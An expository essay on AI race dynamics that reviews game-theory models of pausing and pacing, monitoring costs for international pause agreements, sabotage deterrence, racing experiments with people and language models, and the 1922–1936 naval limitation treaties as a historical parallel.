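When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof is dangerous, because a firm that waits prolongs the risk long after its rival has stopped. It does better to stop on the agreed date without proof. As news travels faster, waiting becomes less dangerous, so each firm holds out for proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops. Once news travels very fast, a firm also loses little by stopping first.

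This is a reason not to assume that every improvement in monitoring helps, but it applies only to a narrow range. In the example, the gap in the middle appears only if trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Trust that low can still support a stop because each period of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster.

The results also depend heavily on the assumptions that firms cannot restart after stopping and that existing technology stops being dangerous once everyone has stopped. If firms could restart, the threat of a renewed race might support either an earlier stop or a longer race. If existing technology stayed dangerous, a high but steady level of danger would not end the race, because firms that already expected disaster would have little left to protect.

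### Pacing instead of stopping

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow AI down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety.

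In the cooperative outcome, the leader waits for the follower to catch up. If the leader is level with safety, it advances at the speed of safety. If it is somewhat ahead of safety, it pauses, sometimes after a short burst of racing. Meanwhile the follower races, and once it catches up, the two advance together no faster than safety does. The leader gives up its advantage in return for a safe future.

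Whether pacing is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk only racing is stable, at high risk only pacing is, and in between both are. In that middle range, a leader's best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one example, the follower always races, and the leader slows down until the follower catches up, then races again. The leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout, which is enough to make it race. An agreement could therefore matter in this range just by changing what each side expects, as in a stag hunt.

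Faster safety research favours pacing, but firms may still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as they can. A leader that is far enough above the safe level never stops racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Pacing is therefore easier to begin early.

Pacing is even harder to sustain when progress is hidden. Suppose safety advances at half of firms' top speed, and rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it. A firm that secretly races during those six months, instead of keeping pace with safety, gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten it. In this theoretical model, seeing a rival's progress sooner never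 does harm, because neither firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops.

### How long a pause could last

An agreement can weaken each month even if everyone complies fully. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause frontier AI while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81 per cent of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas, a source it loses as the gap closes.

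Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling their stock every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that breaks out of the pause later has more computing power to catch up with. After 24 months of compliance, it needs only 5.74 months to do so.

The leader has to discover a breakout within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds, and 1.0 if both race. A country that is caught faces a renewed race, worth 1.0. Breaking out stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, since at that point the gamble is worth 2.5 on average. The amount of monitoring that produces this chance is:

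*discoveries needed per month = 0.383 ÷ months available to respond*

Half the time therefore requires twice the monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so it will pay at most that much. In the main example the costs run as follows:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Does cooperation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
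| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, near the end of the planned three-year pause. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. With a two-month delay in responding to a breakout, cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9. With a verified promise that both countries will do equally good safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable.

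These dates show which terms matter, but they do not predict how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The main example fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation can end at month 12.4.

The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a leader that kept to the full pause would fall behind and still finish first, because the follower could no longer learn from it. The model further assumes that inspectors make no false accusations, and that inspection costs money but exposes no secrets, which leaves out the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman describe. Racing remains a stable outcome throughout.

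The result depends most on the assumed risk of catastrophe in a race, which is 40 per cent in the example but 80 per cent in the scenario behind the model. With the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout with such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

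This is discouraging for long agreements. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's reasoning, the pause would not last five years without much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on the growth of computing power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to enforce restraint. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

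The case for deterrence by sabotage is that it requires very little trust. Governments need not sign anything or admit inspectors, because each can rely on its own spies. A state that tried to race ahead would expect to lose its data centres, so the attempt would not be worth the money. And a government that would never start a dangerous race to punish a cheat might still be willing to sabotage the cheat's training run.

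In Gan's example, if sabotage reduced the payoff for a country caught breaking out from 1.0 to 0, a 22 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter a breakout. The leader would need only about 4.4 months to respond, and the agreement could last to about month 30 instead of month 18.9. This calculation assumes that sabotage works, does not reduce the saboteur's own payoff and does not start a war.

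Critics doubt all three. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the victim may be unable to prove who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. Because the saboteur may escape retaliation, it can carry out its threat more easily, but it may also be tempted to sabotage a rival that is keeping its word. A country that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back. It can also protect itself by hardening and hiding its facilities, which would make any later inspection harder.

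It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters, as Sarah Kreps notes in the same collection. A government could strike too late or attack a harmless project.

In his chapter, James Fearon questions whether sabotage is needed. He argues that even a state with enormous AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons. If he is right, falling behind is survivable, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres is more dangerous. But as Mueller says, leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

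Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a penalty within an agreement than as a substitute for one. An agreement could at least define what counts as a violation, which would reduce the chance of an attack by mistake.

### Racing to end the uncertainty

In her own chapter, Kreps reverses the usual argument: she thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. This uncertainty sharpens the security dilemma. She compares the period with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster and more open path to AGI would shorten the dangerous period.

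AGI might then calm relations directly. Kreps imagines it as a planning tool that could simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and show leaders how a rival might interpret their actions. Rivals could run separate systems but share some methods and assumptions, so they would at least argue from similar forecasts. If most crises escalate through misreading, as she believes, better forecasts would help a great deal.

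The argument is strongest if AGI is far away, because a long period of suspicion gives governments many chances to blunder. Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the period of suspicion will be short anyway, and shortening it would gain little.

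Brundage also thinks speed itself is the danger. He reports that companies' outside safety tests have shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that more mature testing explains some of the faster releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax safeguards if a competitor did.

Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and use of computing power, but a slow race with that much openness would also reduce uncertainty. She concedes that openness poses a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The first state to reveal its progress would risk more in a faster race.

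Openness can also speed up a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds a dangerous capability and can warn the public. Its rival may conclude from the warning that the lab is ahead, and bring forward its own research. In the model, more advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying labs to report would bring more warnings, but also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one.

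Companies can respond quickly to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But in Ding's model, a lab's warnings reduce the expected risk, even though they provoke its rival, when the lab's only reason to speak is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too.

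### A wide lead for one country

The remaining alternative is for one country, usually the United States in this debate, to stay far enough ahead that it has time to be careful. The argument starts from Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind, which Fudenberg and Koh also find in the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen. A country that was a year ahead could use that time to work on safety without asking anyone's permission or having to trust inspectors.

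Gan's numbers support this argument. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. If both countries pause, it falls to 27 per cent, so an agreement adds almost nothing over that period. A lead also makes an agreement easier to enforce. If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

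Policy can widen the lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower lengthens the longest safe pause from 12 to about 15 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 18 per cent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 24 per cent. On these figures, stopping leaks and theft would do more than restricting chips. But Brundage thinks leading companies are far from being able to keep out determined state spies, which makes a wide lead hard to maintain.

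Time runs out on the leader as well. It cannot pause alone for more than a year without being overtaken, whereas two countries together can keep going and reduce the danger much further. The figures also depend heavily on what happens once one country finishes:

| | The first country to finish ends the danger from both | Both countries continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
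| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The middle column assumes that the winner can make the other country's programme safe, perhaps by intervening against it. If it can't, a pause by one country alone barely helps, because the follower's systems remain as dangerous as before. A 24-month joint pause helps more but still leaves a very high risk.

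A lead may also frighten the follower into striking first, or make it less willing to cooperate. In Gan's main example, the two countries expect equal shares of control after a race, and the agreement holds to month 18.9. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the agreement holds only to month 2.9, because the follower has less to gain from a safe, cooperative future in which it stays the junior partner, and a secret breakout becomes more tempting. A leader that wanted a longer pause would have to offer the follower a larger share of what comes after the pause.

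## Experiments and simulation exercises on racing

The models above assume that players work out and make their best choice. Researchers can test how people actually behave by paying volunteers to compete in a simulated race.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play an AI race game. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

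Unsafe development also paid more in each round, but a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

Under these rules, a player in a nine-round race could expect roughly the following number of points:

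| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, two players who always race do much worse than two who never do. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it adds little risk even at the highest level.

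Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that a player's general taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels.

The researchers added the 10 per cent level later, which brought the total to 338 players and 2,888 decisions. Players at that level chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The comparison with the other levels is weak because the researchers ran the three levels one after another over 13 months, and the mix of players changed. South Africans made up 23 per cent of players at the 60 per cent level and 69 per cent at the 10 per cent level.

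Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler version of their analysis, the coefficient is 0.863, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. At that ratio, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 70 per cent chance of choosing it after an Unsafe move.

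Some of this apparent imitation may arise because certain pairs race more than others, which would make the two players' choices look alike even if neither influenced the other. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio for a player who had just chosen Safe fell to about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again the further behind they were.

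Players in the experiment could not talk, make promises or accept a common limit, so the results cannot show whether any of these would have reduced racing. The setback also affected only the player who caused it, whereas the AI disaster in most of the models affects everyone.

### Groups facing a shared disaster

Economists who study climate negotiations have run experiments in which players make promises and risk a shared disaster. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought for the group paid each member 5 cents. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

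When groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, 18 out of 20 avoided the loss. Whether they also knew the size of the loss made no significant difference. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than they had pledged. When groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, all 20 failed. Players in those groups pledged slightly more than the others, about 16 chips each, and then gave about half of that.

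The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the last player can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15, so keeping the promise is also in that player's own interest. With an unknown threshold, each chip after the hundredth cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the whole group, but only 20 cents to the buyer, including the 5-cent payment. The first game is therefore like the stag hunt, in which players cooperate if they trust each other, while the second is a prisoner's dilemma.

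Even a little uncertainty did a lot of damage. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much players knew. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, summarise the results:

| What groups knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided disaster |
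|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

Hurlstone and colleagues also ran their own version with 240 people in Australia, who played ten rounds in groups of six. Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent reached it. Other groups knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and 30 per cent of them reached $120. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70 per cent did. With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance, but the warning did significantly raise contributions in the second half of the game.

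Non-binding promises can help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which half of each group had to give the maximum for three rounds while the other half gave nothing. When players could not communicate, those who had given nothing at first continued to give much less than the others. When players could announce pledges, far more groups avoided disaster, because these richer players signalled that they would make up the difference. The experiment tests coordination directly, but the players knew the contribution threshold for avoiding disaster.

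Reviewing pledges seems to help less. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) found that a review process was more likely to change players' targets and pledges than their contributions, and that any increase in contributions was relatively small.

If advanced AI becomes uncontrollable at some level of capability, nobody knows where that level is, and experts' estimates differ by far more than the few per cent that upset cooperation in these games. Even if governments agreed on a precise limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model, they would not recreate the conditions of the successful games. Falling one chip short of the target in those games brought disaster, whereas a government that slightly exceeded a negotiated limit might suffer no harm.

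Cooperation may be even harder on AI than in the threshold games, where a player who contributed nothing saved money but gained no power over the others. A state that raced while its rival held back might gain such power.

Barrett and Dannenberg propose changing the payoffs. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. If a country would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by free riding, joining becomes its best choice as long as it expects others to join. Their 2012 experiment did not test such penalties.

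### Role-playing the AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies. They spend resources on research, negotiate, and can act in secret, while a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

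Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among other places, and about half the games took place in the UK. Five games were at effective altruism conferences, and members of that movement tend to take AI risk very seriously. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

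Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly in only a "few games", but give no exact number. When teams did agree, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one well-resourced team cheated. Talks in the last turns, when advanced AI was almost ready, rarely satisfied both governments. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

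Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over several game years and then signed a treaty with strict verification. Cooperation also usually required a government to nationalise its companies or form a partnership with them. Chinese teams found this easier than American teams did. Even when everyone kept to a treaty, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI was safe.

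These observations are useful for generating ideas but are weak evidence of cause and effect. The facilitators did not impose a treaty on one group of games to compare it with the rest, and teams that built trust early may simply have had more cooperative members. The three facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on players' moves and wrote the paper with one colleague. They had filled in their report form for only 17 of the 43 games.

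Some of the racing also came from the rules, which were designed to make companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The rarity of agreements is still notable, because many players already worried about AI risk and were free to negotiate.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play, which covered 87 per cent of the human and model records. All eleven occurred among the human players, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two.

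A model can also play a game without keeping track of its state. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 0 to about 33 per cent depending on the story used to present the same game.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, found an even wider spread between models in prisoner's dilemmas about risks such as autonomous weapons. Claude 4.5 Opus chose what was best for both sides together 98 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

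These findings are about particular models and prompts. An arms race simulated with language models could end in peace or escalation depending on which model is used. The findings matter if governments or companies let such models advise them or act for them, but they provide almost no evidence about what governments would do themselves.

### From players to governments

Players in the online race had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A government has months to decide, has advisers and spies to help it, and may believe that its survival is at stake. Its members also disagree with each other, and an election can replace the ones who made a promise.

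The threshold games probably apply best to governments, because their main result comes from the payoffs rather than from anything specific to students. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted from theory that players would cooperate if they knew the threshold but not if they didn't, and the Australian groups showed a similar pattern under different rules. A government that weighed the payoffs in the same way would have the same incentive not to cooperate.

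The amounts people gave are a much poorer guide to how governments would act. With an unknown threshold, theory predicted that purely selfish players would give nothing, yet groups gave nearly 80 chips on average. Governments might be less generous than students, or more careful about their reputations.

Role-players bring knowledge that students lack, but they also bring their own assumptions about the states they play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Chinese teams generally behaved more consistently than American ones and did more to reduce catastrophic risk. Because so many of the games took place in Britain and other Western countries, this result may reflect how AI specialists there imagine the Chinese government more than how it would act. The facilitators also noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

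None of these experiments compares the same AI race with and without a common rule. Researchers could do this cheaply by letting some pairs in Fernández Domingos and Han's game vote on a binding limit on Unsafe choices. The test would be more useful if the software caught only some of the cheating, since a limit that was always enforced would obviously work. It would then show how many pairs adopted a limit and how many players broke it.

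## The naval limitation treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties between the world wars come close to a controlled test of an arms race with and without a common rule. Britain, the United States and Japan were racing to build battleships when they accepted binding limits in 1922. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, after which all three resumed building battleships.

### How the race ended

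The race was in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried a navy's heaviest guns. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". Japan's naval leaders saw the American programme as a threat and won approval for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, did not want to lose first place to the Americans.

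All three countries soon felt the cost. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by the historian John Maurer in The National Interest, reports that Japan's naval budget rose from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. It adds that a slump in 1921 shrank the British economy by 9.7 per cent and the Japanese economy by more than 8 per cent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had championed the Japanese programme, said he was at his wit's end. British newspapers that usually supported the navy attacked new battleships as a waste of money.

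The United States could best afford to keep building warships, but Congress did not want to. Senator William Borah, who had fought to keep the country out of the League of Nations, wanted to disprove Wilson's claim that staying out would require a bigger navy. He introduced a resolution telling the president to call a conference with Britain and Japan. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association for naval professionals, President Warren Harding resisted, wavered as public support for disarmament peaked, and gave in. Harding still wanted the ships, and if the other powers refused to cut their navies, he planned to blame them and ask Congress to pay for a race.

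The conference opened in Washington on November 12, 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, surprised the delegates by listing the ships each country should give up. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), he offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain scrapped 23 and Japan 25. Eight of the Japanese ships existed only as plans.

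The hardest dispute was over Japan's share. Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength in capital ships, and Hughes offered 60. Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on British and American fortifications in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because he believed that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines.

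Hughes also had help from the Black Chamber, a secret American codebreaking office that was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, describes a cable from November 28 that listed Tokyo's fallback positions. Japan's delegates were to ask for 70 per cent, then 65, then 60 if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and get a freeze on Pacific defences. The final deal closely matched the third option.

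The codebreakers probably made Hughes more confident about holding out for 60 per cent, but their influence is easy to overstate. Markle finds that Hughes had settled on his ratio before the conference and barely changed his plan. The American ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that the Japanese government would not support an extreme position, and the pressure on all three governments to reach some agreement had other causes. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) likewise calls the decrypted cables "of mixed importance", while crediting them with helping to bring Japan down to its minimum.

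The Japanese had to guess at American intentions. Katō Tomosaburō warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, a new race could leave Japan with less than 60 per cent of American naval strength. Congress might not have paid for that race, so the agreement rested partly on a threat that the United States might never have carried out.

### The terms

The five powers signed the treaty on February 6, 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these ceilings on total tonnage:

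| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Writers usually give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the tonnages work out at about 1.67 for France and Italy.

The main rules were:

- No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches.
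- No country could start a new capital ship for ten years, apart from two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements.
- Most carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, though each country could have two of up to 33,000.
- Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but countries could build as many as they liked.
- The United States, Britain and Japan could not add fortifications or naval bases on listed Pacific territories, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan). Hawaii, Singapore and Japan's main islands were exempt.

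The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and after that any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. It also required a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology.

No inspectors checked compliance, and members only had to tell each other when they began and finished a replacement ship and how large it was. A battleship took about four years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch, so governments could count ships without learning many other secrets. This largely avoided the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. However, a ship's size was harder to check, and Italy later built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit and misreported their size.

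### What the treaty changed

According to Arms Control Wonk, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The total, nearly 1.8 million tons, is more than the three countries kept, but it includes many unfinished ships and some on which construction had not begun.

Leo Amery, the British minister for the navy, told Parliament in March 1923 that the navy's net budget had fallen from £83.4 million to £58 million in two years, a cut of 30 per cent (Hansard, 1923). He said that without the treaty, new battleships would soon have added £15 million to £20 million a year.

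Amery had good reason to credit the treaty, but it does not explain the whole cut. A year earlier, Austen Chamberlain had told Parliament that planned naval spending for 1922–23 was about £19.4 million lower than the navy had first proposed. He attributed £11.1 million of this to stopping work on four battlecruisers because of the treaty and the remaining £8.3 million to other savings, though he warned against separating the two too sharply (Hansard, 1922). Britain had also got rid of nearly 2.5 million tons of warships between the end of the war and the treaty, about four times as much as it gave up under the treaty itself.

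Japan's naval spending also fell, from almost a third of the national budget in 1921 to about 15 per cent of national spending in 1924–25, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1925).

The order in which countries scrapped their ships is better evidence that the common rule mattered. Britain had already sent 17 capital ships to the breakers by March 1923. The United States had stopped work on 11 new ships but would not break them up until every signatory had ratified the treaty. Japan had disarmed five older ships and was also waiting. The United States and Japan were willing to cut their fleets, but they did not want to finish until the other signatories were bound.

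### Where the competition went

The competition moved to cruisers, smaller warships that navies used for scouting and protecting trade. The treaty limited their size but not their number, and navies aimed for the maximum size. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who concluded that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of these ships. Japan took the lead in heavy cruiser design and intended the new ships to substitute for battleships. Navies also built more advanced destroyers and submarines.

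Arms Control Wonk goes too far in calling the ten-year battleship holiday a "fiction" for this reason. A heavy cruiser weighed less than a third as much as the largest battleship the treaty allowed. Britain, the United States and Japan started only two battleships between the signing of the treaty and the end of 1936. Both were British and permitted by the treaty.

The limits also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers. The treaty let countries convert ships they would otherwise have scrapped, and the United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan built a carrier of under 10,000 tons, too small to count under the treaty's definition. The negotiators had put their strictest limits on capital ships, the weapon that had mattered most in the last war. In 1923, Amery told Parliament that every naval staff still considered these ships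 the mainstay of battle. In 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft sank capital ships at Pearl Harbor.

In 1927, President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to limit cruisers and other smaller warships. France and Italy stayed away. Britain wanted a large number of light cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer ships with heavier guns. The talks collapsed after six weeks. Britain and the United States were on friendly terms, but they needed different navies, which made it hard to agree on what an equal limit would be.

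The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did better. Its text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. The three largest naval powers also accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and an escalator clause let the three powers exceed them if naval construction by a country outside the limits threatened their security.

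### The breakdown

Some Japanese officers had opposed the limits from the start. On the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, Katō Kanji, a senior naval adviser to the delegation, shouted in tears that "war with America starts now". He later led the Fleet Faction, which wanted to match the British and American navies in the western Pacific. The rival Treaty Faction thought Japan could not win a shipbuilding race. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō had argued that the ratio helped Japan because it also limited two much richer countries.

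The Fleet Faction gained ground after the 1930 naval treaty, as nationalists and the armed forces took more control of Japanese politics. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi a few months after his government signed the treaty. On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, continued to oppose large increases in military spending until rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

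European governments weakened the system too. In 1935, Britain made a separate agreement allowing Germany to build a larger navy than the Treaty of Versailles permitted. France then began building battleships that put it over its limit on new construction, and cited the agreement when Britain complained.

Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in London in March 1936. It limited the size of ships and guns and required members to exchange building plans, but it set no ceilings on total tonnage. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand lowers the maximum gun size for battleships to 14 inches, but restores the 16-inch limit if any party to the Washington Treaty did not agree by April 1, 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit returned to 16 inches.

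On January 1, 1937, the day after the old limits expired, Britain began two battleships. Later that year, Japan secretly began the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The United States also started a battleship that year, but had moved slowly until then. Arms Control Wonk notes that in 1936 the US Navy did not plan to reach even the strength the treaties allowed until 1942.

### Whether the treaties restrained anyone

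Supporters credit the treaties with more than a decade of restraint when the powers badly needed to save money. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1991) called them "an instructive example of the mutual benefits of arms control at sea". Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues instead that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made, so the treaties held only while no major power badly wanted to break them.

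Much of the record supports him. Since 1919, the British government had told its armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years. Katō Tomosaburō said of his building programme that he wanted to "scrap it when given a chance". In Richardson's model, a recession like that of 1921 would increase fatigue in all three countries and slow their arming even without a treaty.

But a government that wants to stop may not be willing to stop alone. Japanese naval leaders accepted a ratio they disliked because they feared that a failed conference would start an even faster race. Lloyd George's government expected the Americans to overtake Britain unless Britain agreed to "overwhelming expenditure". All three powers were close to being in a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. The treaty gave them that assurance. Britain began two battleships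 on the first day it was permitted to, which suggests that by 1936, when it had new reasons to want battleships, the limits were stopping it from building them.

The case is also evidence that hostile states can agree on military limits. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada's finding that, just as the treaty cut both fleets, Japan's defence policy adopted the idea that war with the United States was inevitable. Japan therefore agreed to limits with a country it expected to fight. Costlow is right that the treaty did not make the two countries friends, but it still saved them money.

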